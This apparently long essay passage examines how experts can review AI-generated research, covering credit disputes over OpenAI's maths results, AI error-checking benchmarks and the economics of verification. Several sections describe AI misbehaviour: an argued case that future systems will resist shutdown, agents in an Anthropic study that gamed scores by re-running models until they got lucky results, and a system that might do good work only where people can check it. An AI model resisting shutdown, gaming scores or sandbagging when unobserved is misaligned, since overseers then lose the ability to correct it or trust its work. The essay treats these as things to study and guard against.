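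These precedents were harder to find than the solutions to the Erdős problems. A search for the theorem might have found nothing. Somebody had to read the proof, pick out its key step, and remember having seen it before. Miller could do so because he had written the earlier paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result about groups until he studied it as he would a human's work. Experts raised the objections over several days, as they read nearly 250 pages.

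The critics disagreed about how serious the fault was. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately disregarding earlier work and called this research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result about groups "creative and at the same time elementary".

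An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, also argues that naming a person as the author of an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it came about. This is reasonable, but the critics were asking whose ideas the proof used, not who wrote it.

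The missing credit affects what readers should conclude about Astra, though not whether either theorem is true. Combining two recent ideas is a different achievement from ending a decade without progress. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says an earlier OpenAI result also failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature.

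OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October with procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. These procedures depend on somebody recognising the borrowed ideas, which is difficult if the proof is hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the release. The colleague said if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

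It would take less work to send each draft, before publication, to the researchers who wrote the closest earlier papers. They can often recognise their own ideas quickly, but they also have an interest in getting credit.

### Whether a new result matters

A problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody tried it, so its age is a poor measure of its importance. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao warns that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that many of the easier ones have been seriously studied by few people.

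Reviewers also find importance hard to predict. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores of 414 accepted papers with their citation counts seven years later and found no significant correlation. Scores did correlate with citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, so reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out influential ones. Citations are a crude measure, since they don't show whether companies or governments used the work.

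Sometimes it is better to wait before judging a result's value. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. By August, it could list five papers that followed from the result. This use by other researchers is better evidence of the result's value than a reviewer's guess in May would have been. A reviewer who has to decide now can at least ask who would do something differently if the result were true. For the imagined paper, somebody training a small mathematics model might sort the data first, which takes almost no effort to try.

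The times below are guesses for the imagined paper and assume a specialist. Machine time is negligible.

| Check | Expert time | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match each conclusion to the results behind it | 30 minutes to 1 hour | One expert finds the claims no broader than the evidence | Whether other experts would agree |
| Get two more independent opinions and compare reasons | 2 to 4 hours | The verdict doesn't depend on one reader | Mistakes that all three share |
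| Search for the finding under several names and read the closest papers | 2 to 3 hours | No match where the reviewer looked | Work under other names or in other languages |
| Trace the main idea and check the credit | 1 to 3 hours, or days for a long proof | The paper credits the sources the reviewer recognises | Sources the reviewer doesn't know |
| Identify who would use the result, and how | 15 minutes | The result has at least one plausible use | How much influence it will have |

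### Arguments that no experiment can settle yet

Some research is conceptual and may have no results table at all. For example, a paper might argue that future AI systems will resist being switched off. Nobody can test this directly, because the systems don't exist yet. Suppose the argument runs as follows:

1. The system will pursue a long-term goal.
2. It can't achieve that goal if somebody switches it off.
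3. It will be able to recognise this and do something about it.
4. Therefore it will try to stop people from switching it off.

A reviewer can start by checking whether the argument uses its terms consistently. If "pursue a long-term goal" means only that the system usually finishes long tasks, step 1 may be easy to accept, but it is too weak to support step 4. The conclusion follows only if the system acts to bring about its goal even when doing so isn't part of the task. An argument that uses the weak meaning in one step and the strong meaning in another fails, even if each step sounds plausible.

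Next, the reviewer can assume that the first three steps are true and ask whether the conclusion follows, much as the Kosmos experts did for interpretations. It helps to look for a counterexample, such as a system that pursues its goal only by means its operators allow and accepts being switched off when they decide to. That system fits the first three steps but not the conclusion, so the argument needs another premise to exclude it, which the author then has to defend.

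Applying the argument to a familiar case can show which premise matters most. A chess program tries to win and can't win if somebody closes it, but it does nothing to prevent this. This doesn't refute the argument, because a chess program doesn't satisfy step 3. But the example shows that having a goal isn't enough to make a system resist being closed, and that much depends on what the system understands about its own situation.

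Experiments can test some premises on current systems. Researchers could give a model a long task, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and record what it does. If it interferes with the shutdown, the result supports a narrow claim about that model under those conditions. Extending the claim to future systems is an interpretation that risks going too far, like Kosmos's claim about membranes.

The reviewer can also check how confidently the paper states its conclusion. If a reader gives each of the first three steps an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%, so this argument doesn't justify saying that the systems "will" resist, even if the missing premise is granted. The conclusion might still be likely for other reasons, but the author would have to give them.

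These checks might take a specialist two or three hours for a short argument, plus time to look up earlier versions and known objections. If the argument passes, the reviewer can say that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true of systems nobody has built. Two experts can agree on the logic and still disagree about step 1. Their reviews are most useful if they identify that step and say what evidence would change their minds, so that nobody rechecks the parts they agree on.

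## Ways to make expensive checks cheaper

Reviewers of the imagined paper spend much of their time working out things its author already knew, such as how many learning rates the system tried or which orderings it abandoned. The author could supply that information with the paper. People could also agree on a test before the experiment, which would leave less to argue about afterwards. AI systems could also do part of the checking.

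### Asking the producer for more

A registered plan is a dated description of an experiment that the author deposits before running it, where nobody can change it later. For the imagined paper, it would name the two orderings, the learning rates for each method, the number of runs, the benchmark, and the smallest gain that would count as a success. If the author also releases a complete log, a program can list every run the paper leaves out. With that list, a reviewer might need only 20 minutes to read the reasons for the missing runs, instead of one or two hours to compare the reported runs with all the runs (both times are guesses).

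AI systems can keep such records with little extra effort. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that worked for just under 14 hours in two rounds, first on artificial data and then, for about six hours, on real sea temperatures. Each task had a text file with criteria for finishing it and a history that could be extended but not rewritten. Only a managing agent could write to these files, so the agents doing the work couldn't alter their own record. The agent's hypothesis failed review twice, the agent had to fix a bug in its statistics, and people intervened four times, all details that a finished paper usually leaves out.

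This is one case from the team that built the system. A dishonest producer could also falsify its files, and complete logs take a long time to read. The logs greatly helped the AI auditor that looked for hidden faults in AI-run projects, but a person with hundreds of files first needs to know which file supports which claim.

#### Blueprints

Ma proposes that authors publish a blueprint with the paper, a diagram that shows what each claim depends on. The idea comes from a tool that Lean users plan long formal proofs with. Terence Tao and his collaborators used it to formalise a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It let contributors, including non-experts, each work on one lemma without keeping the whole proof in mind.

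An author builds a blueprint in five steps:

1. Write each central claim as a separate node.
2. Add nodes for the evidence and assumptions behind it, and draw "supports" links from them to the claim. Other nodes can define a term or record an open question.
3. If several premises establish a claim only when taken together, connect them through a "synthesis" node that explains how.
4. Give each node a status, working from the bottom up. A claim moves from draft to stated to supported, and evidence from missing to cited to verified.
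5. Run about a dozen automatic rules, which warn about problems such as circular support or a "supported" claim with nothing behind it.

A small blueprint for the imagined paper could look like this:

| Node | Type | Content | Status | Supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Claim | Easy-first order improves mathematical reasoning in language models | Supported | |
| C2 | Claim | Easy-first order raises the benchmark score by 2.8 points | Supported | C1 |
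| S1 | Synthesis | The order caused the gap if E1, A1 and A2 all hold | Stated | C2 |
| E1 | Evidence | Logs of five runs per method, averaging 64.0 and 61.2 | Verified | S1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Both methods had equal tuning | Given | S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | No test problem is in the training data | Given | S1 |

A reviewer who knows about tuning can go straight to A1, ask for the configuration files, and find that the baseline was run with only one learning rate. The reviewer then attaches a "risk" node to C2. The author can retune the baseline and add the result as evidence that addresses the risk, or move C2 back from "supported" to "stated". Someone else can check A2 by searching the training data for test problems, without reading the rest of the argument.

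The table also shows that C1, a broad claim about reasoning, rests entirely on one benchmark score. The automatic rules wouldn't flag this, because C1 has a supporting node. Nor would they flag that nobody tried hard-first order, since no node mentions it. In mathematics, Lean checks whether a lemma is proved, but a status in a blueprint is only the author's opinion. Ma accepts that an author can hide the hard part of an argument in one vague node, and that a dishonest author can invent a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose.

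It is still untested whether blueprints save reviewers time. Ma has built a working prototype and proposes comparing how long reviewers take, and how many errors they find, with and without a blueprint. The overall saving will depend on how many people check the paper. If a blueprint took five hours to make and saved each checker one hour, five people would have to check the paper to recover the time spent making it, and many papers never get that many. Earlier schemes for structured publishing stalled largely because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma expects AI agents to do much of this work, but a person would then have to check that the agent's diagram matches the paper's argument.

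### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Much of the work of judging a result is deciding what would have counted as success. An author can decide this in advance by stating a prediction, by agreeing to compare the method with a standard baseline that somebody else has tuned, or by sending the model to a third party that holds a hidden test set and returns only a score.

The sea-temperature study used a stated prediction and standard baselines. Under a rule the agent registered beforehand, its forecasting method had to beat three simple forecasts by a statistically significant margin. These were no change, the long-term average, and AR(1), which predicts each month from the one before. The table gives the errors Chen and colleagues report for 84 test months, where lower is better.

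| Months ahead | Agent's method | No change | Long-term average | AR(1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.773 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.562 | 0.773 | 0.508 |
| 6 | 0.796 | 0.907 | 0.773 | 0.766 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 1.154 | 0.773 | 0.879 |

The method failed at all four ranges. Without the rule, the agent could have reported that the method cut the squared error of one-month forecasts by 88% compared with the long-term average, which is true but misleading. A reviewer would have needed to know that AR(1) was the fairer comparison. With the rule, checking the verdict takes a minute or two, once someone has confirmed that the rule is sensible and that the agent wrote it before the run.

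Sharing a tuned baseline spreads the cost of tuning across the papers that use it. At the earlier prices for the small model, trying twenty learning rates costs $240 in computing and $480 for six hours of expert time. If 50 papers used the result, the cost would be $14.40 per paper. The comparison would be fair only if the papers used the same model, data and computing budget.

#### When the score stops tracking ability

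A fixed test also gives people and AI systems something to aim at. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its real ability and an unrelated part, which comes from luck or from quirks of the test, such as accepting answers only in one format. If the two parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of a model's lead over the average that reflects real ability is, on average,

σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_u²)

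where σ_a and σ_u are the standard deviations of ability and of the unrelated part across the candidate models. If ability varies by 2 points and the unrelated part by 1, the share is 4/5, so a model that scores 5 points above average is really about 4 points better. Now suppose an AI system tries thousands of variants and finds many that exploit the format, so that the unrelated part varies by 4 points. The share falls to 4/20, and the same 5-point lead represents only 1 point of ability. The test hasn't changed, and nobody needs to have cheated.

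The usual defences are to keep the problems secret, limit the number of scored attempts, and use a fresh set once for the final result. Writing 1,000 fresh problems at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. If 200 papers share them, that is 50 minutes per paper, but authors learn a little more about how to score well each time the test's owner returns a score. People therefore have to keep replacing the test, and they also have to decide whether it measures what they care about.

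### Letting AI systems check

In early 2025, AI models were poor at finding errors in research papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. For every error it found, a person would have had to dismiss about 15 other flags.

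Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into sections, gives the harder ones more computing, and has several AI agents examine them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAT found 89.7% of 29 mathematical errors from SPOT, while a single request to the same model found 55.2%. Comparing PAT's 89.7% with o3's 21.1% is misleading, because the Google team marked answers less strictly and used only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. o3 was already relatively good at finding errors in equations and proofs, and had found 62.6% of those in SPOT with four attempts. The corrections had also been public for some time, so a newer model may have seen them in training.

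Most newer benchmarks plant errors in existing papers, so that the testers know where they are. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, assembled 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error that undermines one of its main claims. The following four tests report detection rates:

- *To Err Is Human* (2025) covers published AI papers. People also checked all 316 flags that the AI checker raised on 60 of them.
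- Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested the system that reviewed papers for AAAI, a large AI conference.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, many of them by deleting text.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared twelve systems on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. One was their own, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that check algebra and arithmetic, and reads the cited papers.

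| Test | Best system's detection rate | Share of its flags that were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Son and colleagues | 21.1% of 91 real errors | 93.9% |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60.0% of 90 planted errors | 16.8% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 63.9% of 783 planted errors | Not reported |
| Litvak | 71 of 100 planted errors | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 70.6% of 177 planted errors | 2.8% |
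| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% of 180 planted errors | 13% |

The last column mixes definitions. Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched a known error, while Zubeldia and colleagues counted only flags that were clearly wrong. AI systems and programs made those judgements, and Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematics flags were false. Across the leading systems, it rejected 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems.

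How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model and the instructions. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 63.9% of the errors in the machine-learning papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1%. Detailed instructions raised the share found by the coding agent Claude Code from 34.4% to 73.3%. The statement "an AI reviewed this paper" therefore means little without the model and the instructions.

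Planted errors also tend to be faults in a particular sentence or equation. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded problems with missing controls, interpretation and importance because these have no clear right answer. The AAAI system found 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. Litvak pooled the output of every system and found that seven errors had gone undetected, all of them omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures, and no system flagged that the researchers might have measured something else.

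Pooling the systems' findings still raised the number of errors found from 71, for the best single system, to 93. But when several AI reviewers all approve a paper, their agreement isn't necessarily strong evidence, because they may have overlooked the same thing. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), nine AI judges shared so many mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

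#### AI reviewers at real conferences

AAAI gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper. Human reviewers still reviewed every paper, and the AI reviews contained no scores. In the survey Biswas and colleagues ran afterwards, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at spotting technical errors, but more likely to contain technical errors and to exaggerate minor issues. Nearly half of the reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught. Some complained that the long reviews gave them more work.

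PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers for two other conferences, STOC and ICML, but only the papers' authors saw the results. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap in their theory, and 31% had run new experiments because of it. However, only 64.8% of them, and 55.8% of the 124 STOC respondents, said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can dismiss a mistaken objection faster than a reviewer who is new to the paper, because they know their own work.

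#### The time that flags take

Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain one serious error each, and an expert needs 15 minutes to decide whether a flag is right.

| Checker | Errors found | False alarms | Expert hours | Hours per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds 70%, two false alarms per paper | 14 | 200 | 53.5 | 3.8 |
| Finds 90%, two false alarms per paper | 18 | 200 | 54.5 | 3.0 |
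| Finds 70%, one false alarm per five papers | 14 | 20 | 8.5 | 0.6 |

With the first checker, the expert spends 50 of the 53.5 hours on false alarms. Raising the detection rate catches four more errors but saves no time, while reducing false alarms saves 45 hours. Running a weak checker repeatedly makes the problem worse. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run of a model raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten runs then produce about 100 issues and find the critical error once on average.

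Even the first checker compares well with unaided people. If reviewers spent two hours on each paper and found 30% of the errors, roughly as in the BMJ trial, they would need 200 hours to find six errors, or about 33 hours per error. This comparison covers only the kinds of errors that AI systems can find.

Correct flags can waste time too. Of the 316 flags in *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 but considered only 86 of them substantive. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers. Reading them at five minutes each would take over four hours per paper, although producing them cost about 30 cents. A checker that ranked its comments well would save much of this time, but respondents to the AAAI survey said that judging importance was one of the AI reviewers' main weaknesses.

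If a checker finds nothing, the paper is somewhat more likely to be sound. If a paper has a 50% chance of one serious error, and a checker that catches 70% of such errors finds none, confidence that the paper is sound rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. With the reviewer who found 30% of errors, it rises to only 59%. A clean result is no evidence against an error that no system can detect, such as an experiment missing from the paper.

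### Whether better checkers would be enough

Jayaram and colleagues argue that human checking is the ideal but can't keep pace with automated research, so AI has to take over part of the work. They expect AI to move from helping authors and reviewers to writing reviews that a person then judges. Eventually there might be an archive that admits only papers an AI system has examined over several rounds. They want people to remain involved, and warn that reviewers could lose their skills and authors could learn to game the checkers.

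Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, partly because journals and universities reward papers that look plausible. Paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) can use cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. This is a strong objection to relying on better AI to produce papers, but a weaker one to relying on better AI to check them, because a good checker would reject a bad paper whoever produced it.

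The mills still have an advantage because they can produce papers cheaply. Suppose a checker stops 90% of worthless papers, and a mill can produce them for $15 each, the lowest price Kong and colleagues give for a fully automated paper. The mill can spend $1,500 on 100 papers and get ten accepted, at $150 each. If it can also run the checker privately, it can revise each paper until it passes, and the 90% rejection rate no longer applies. The checker is then a fixed test, with the same risk that papers score well without being good. Kong and colleagues note that automated reviews can already be lenient or open to manipulation. Limits on submissions would help, as would checks that the mill can't practice on.

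Ma's other reason is that better generation lets one person produce many more papers, while someone has to apply better verification to each paper separately. The AAAI pilot partly answers this, since AI reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in a day. But if a person then spent an hour on the comments for each paper, the total would be 22,977 hours, or nearly 13 years of full-time work. Ma's argument therefore depends on how much human time each paper needs after the AI has finished. That time is currently far from zero, but the argument would be much weaker if AI checkers became accurate enough for people to act on their verdicts directly.

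Zong and Zhang give a reason for human involvement that holds however accurate the checker is. Accepted claims enter a shared record for which people and institutions have to answer, so people must be able to understand the evidence and contest it. This requires a named person who can trace a decision back to its evidence, which may take far less time than a full review. That person doesn't have to repeat every check. A journal editor, for example, already answers for papers that other people refereed. The danger is that the named person approves whatever the AI recommends.

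#### Sharing the checks people already do

Researchers check papers all the time when they teach them, build on them or run their code, but most of that work stays in private notes. Zong and Zhang propose a Community Verification Layer, a shared system that would store each check with the exact claim and version it covers, the evidence, the effort it took, any conflicts of interest and any use of AI. Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, because experiments in other fields show that visible opinions influence later ones. Contributors would be identified to the system but could use a pseudonym in public.

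Sharing checks could save time. In the earlier example, three reviewers and twenty later users each spent six hours checking one paper, or 138 hours in total. If the reviewers published their checks and each user needed only half an hour to read them, the total would be 28 hours. But the users would have to trust the reviewers and would inherit any of the reviewers' mistakes.

The system would also suggest what to check next. Zong and Zhang give an illustrative score for each possible task:

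priority = (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × gain) / cost

Fit is how well the task suits the checker's skills, value is how much depends on the claim, and gain is what this particular check would add. Using invented scores from 0 to 1, take a researcher who could either write another summary of a famous paper or retune the imagined paper's baseline:

| Task | Fit | Uncertainty | Value | Neglectedness | Independence | Gain | Hours | Priority |
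| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another summary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0026 |
| First retuning of the baseline | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.026 |

The retuning comes out about ten times higher, even though it takes six times as long. The ranking is only as good as the six scores that somebody has to estimate for every task. Zong and Zhang want pilot projects to test whether the rankings predict which checks are worthwhile. They also recognise that people could flood the system with worthless papers, and that even the label "unverified" might make a paper look respectable. They propose recording papers freely but rationing experts' attention, starting with a basic check that each submission is complete.

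## Working out which automated research can be reviewed at scale

Rationing experts' attention requires knowing how much each output will use. The table below lists the expert times from the earlier checks. "Measured" means somebody timed people doing the work, and "estimated" covers informed guesses and assumptions.

| Check | Expert time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the formal statement of a theorem | Minutes with familiar definitions, perhaps half an hour otherwise | Estimated |
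| Referee a proof in prose | 20 hours, more for a hard paper | Estimated |
| Write and review a specification for one small function | 40 minutes | Measured |
| Compare the code behind the main result with the written method | 3 to 6 hours | Estimated |
| Reproduce a few selected results | Up to 3.8 hours | Measured, in a one-day event |
| Re-run a whole paper and prepare its files for release | 8 hours | Measured, at a political science journal |
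| Retune a baseline that has one important setting | 6 hours, plus 30 training runs | Estimated |
| Review a medical paper, missing about two-thirds of its serious errors | Just under 2 hours | Measured |
| Review a design and run one missing control | 5 to 7 hours, plus 5 training runs | Estimated |
| Match conclusions to results and get two more opinions | 2.5 to 5 hours | Estimated |
| Search for the same finding in earlier work | 2 to 3 hours | Estimated |

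The figures for how long it takes to check baselines, designs and interpretations are mostly guesses, although these checks take up a large share of the time. Journals have timed the work of re-running analyses because they have to pay for it. The only reviewers who were timed judging a design missed most of the serious errors, so a review that caught most of them would probably take much longer.

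### From hours to papers

A simple formula turns these times into a limit:

outputs reviewable = review capacity / Σ (share of outputs that need the check × hours per check)

Review capacity is the number of expert hours available in a given period. The sum is the average time one output needs. A check that every output needs has a share of 1.

Suppose an AI system writes machine-learning papers like the imagined one. Each paper takes 14.5 hours to review: 1 for the code, 0.5 for re-running it, 6 for the baseline, 4 for the design and 3 for the interpretation. Five full-time reviewers have 200 hours a week in total, enough for about 13.8 papers (200 / 14.5). The table shows how four changes would affect that number.

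| Change | Hours per paper | Papers per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Checking and re-running the code takes no expert time | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Reviewers judge the design before the baseline, and 60% of papers fail there | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| Fifty papers share one tuned baseline | 8.6 | 23.2 |
| Code, re-running and baselines all take no expert time | 7.0 | 28.6 |

Eliminating the time spent on the first two checks would add fewer than two papers a week, because they take only 1.5 of the 14.5 hours. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit programmers call Amdahl's law. Judging the design early needs no new technology and helps more, because reviewers can skip the baseline and interpretation checks for the 60% of papers that fail on design.

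The assumed times for code and re-running are lower than those in the first table, and would suit a small, well-packaged paper with an AI tool doing the first comparison of code and text. If checking the code took 4.5 hours and re-running it took 8, each paper would need 25.5 hours, and the same reviewers could handle only 7.8 papers a week. If those two checks then took no reviewer time, the reviewers could handle nearly twice as many, but still no more than 15.4 a week.

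The FARS system wrote about 67 papers a week. At 14.5 expert hours each, reviewing them all would take roughly 970 hours a week, the work of 24 full-time reviewers.

People can review formal proofs at scale when the theorems share definitions. Suppose another system proves theorems that all use the same few definitions. Experts spend 20 hours checking the definitions once, then 15 minutes on each new statement. With 200 hours a week, they can review 720 theorems in the first week and 800 in each week after that. These times are also illustrative. The definitions behind the Riemann Hypothesis proof were already in a shared library, which is partly why people could certify it in a day.

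Those 800 checks establish only that the theorems are true. If experts also spent 2.5 hours looking for earlier work on each theorem, they could check about 73 a week. It can therefore be feasible to review a stream of proofs at scale for truth but not for novelty.

### The pull towards checkable work

More computing power lets an organisation produce more research but doesn't give its reviewers more time, so the extra research is useful soonest where a program can check the whole claim. If a program can check only part of the claim, the paper still has to wait for a human reviewer.

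The tasks that Wei considers easiest to train AI systems for are largely ones that people can already review with little effort, which gives organisations another reason to automate them.

Authors can make their work faster to review by narrowing their claims. A reviewer can check "easy-first order raises this benchmark score by 2.8 points" in much less time than "easy-first order improves mathematical reasoning". But if every author narrows their claims until a program can check them, questions without a benchmark may get less attention.

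### Anthropic's automated researchers

In one project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, people built the checks first. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, including deception, flattering users and helping with harmful requests.

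For each kind of behaviour, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

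The program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its overall score is 0, while an ordinary average would be one-third. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

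| Question | Who or what answered it |
| --- | --- |
| Did the behaviour improve on the benchmarks? | The scoring program, with AI judges for some answers |
| Did the improvement carry over to a benchmark the agents never saw? | The same |
| Did the model keep its general abilities? | Tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions |
| Did it behave better in open-ended conversations? | An AI auditor and an AI judge |
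| Did the agent break the rules or misdescribe its method? | AI monitors |
| Which behaviours should the agents work on, and do the benchmarks measure them? | People |
| What would experienced researchers have proposed? | 28 people |

People's most important task was checking the benchmarks. They read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses for each candidate before accepting it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't say how long this took. If each item took two minutes, 50 benchmarks would have taken about 83 hours. The agents produced 1,601 methods, so this would be about three minutes per method. Reviewing each method as a separate paper, at 14.5 hours per paper, would have taken more than 23,000 hours.

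For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find, rather than as a direct comparison.

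#### What the automatic checks let through

The test of general abilities was easier to pass than it sounds. A method failed only if the new model's 95% interval on some test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, failing usually takes a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet every reported method passed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point this out, but an organisation that looked only at whether a method passed would have missed these drops.

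Anthropic's models also filled most of the roles. Claude Opus 4.8 was both researcher and monitor, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the conversations, so they could share blind spots. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, but nobody knows how many they missed. In 26 of the 39, the agent had re-run the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

The study therefore supports only the claim that each method improves certain scores without a collapse in three others. It doesn't establish that the improvement would survive further training or that the model would behave well in real use. The agents also can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. The two papers that expert reviewers rejected were written by AI agents working on more open-ended research questions, without a score to aim at.

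### Three classes of alignment research

The ten behaviours were a favourable choice because they already had benchmarks. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research into three classes, ordered from easiest to hardest to evaluate.

| Class | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number go up" | See whether a clear measure improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
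| Normal science | Judge the experiment, its interpretation and its predictions | Finding out when a model pretends to share its developers' goals |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Arguing about what future systems will want |

Carlsmith thinks that people evaluate normal science fairly well because experiments keep testing ideas against the world and mathematics has strong methods for checking arguments, even without a computer. Fields with less of either make slower progress. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Conceptual research mostly lacks both, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in philosophy and in predicting the future.

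One critic called the three classes a distraction from the simpler distinction between claims that are easy to verify and claims that are hard to verify. Carlsmith replied that people also need to know what makes a claim easy or hard to verify. That seems right, because a reviewer can do something about a missing experiment but can't tell what to do next from the label "hard to verify" alone.

A single project can also mix classes of research. Anthropic's agents worked on "number go up" problems, but deciding whether a benchmark captures deception requires defining deception, which is partly conceptual work. People did that work before the agents started, so the figure of three minutes per method doesn't include it.

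Carlsmith also separates checking an output from checking the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still find out who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Similarly, researchers could train an AI system on problems they can grade, test it on harder problems they can barely grade, and use the results to decide how far to trust it on problems they can't grade. Reviewers might then need to check only a sample of its output, which would lower the shares in the capacity formula.

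That saving depends on the system behaving the same way when nobody can check its work, so the method would fail if the system deliberately did good work only where people could check. Mistakes may also do more harm in alignment research than elsewhere. Developers can try again after a faulty idea ruins a training run, but they may not be able to if the idea is part of the argument that a dangerous system is safe.

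Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, because automated experiments could improve the methods for evaluating other research. For example, AI systems could run thousands of tests of ways to help people judge difficult arguments. Experiments like these are the easiest research to review, and their results could make the hardest kind easier to check, though nobody yet knows how much this would help.

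### Two economic models

#### When machines outrun checkers

Catalini and colleagues put the imbalance between production and checking into a model of the whole economy. They arrange tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. For a task at position i, the two costs are:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a fixed budget. These costs depend on computing power and accumulated knowledge, the wage, how long a mistake takes to come to light, and the checker's experience.

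Suppose the wage is 1, K is 0.4, and firms can afford to verify only the easiest 30% of tasks. AI then takes over the easiest 40%, so 10% of all tasks are done by AI and go unverified. If K doubles, AI takes over 80% of tasks, and the unverified share rises to 50%.

The two costs divide tasks into four zones. Applied to research, they might look like this:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
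| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": a formal proof that uses trusted definitions | "Runaway Risk Zone": a machine-learning paper with a broad claim about large models |
| Expensive to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": a delicate laboratory measurement that another laboratory can quickly confirm | "Pure Tacit Zone": choosing a field's direction for the next decade |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, because competition gives firms a reason to use the work anyway.

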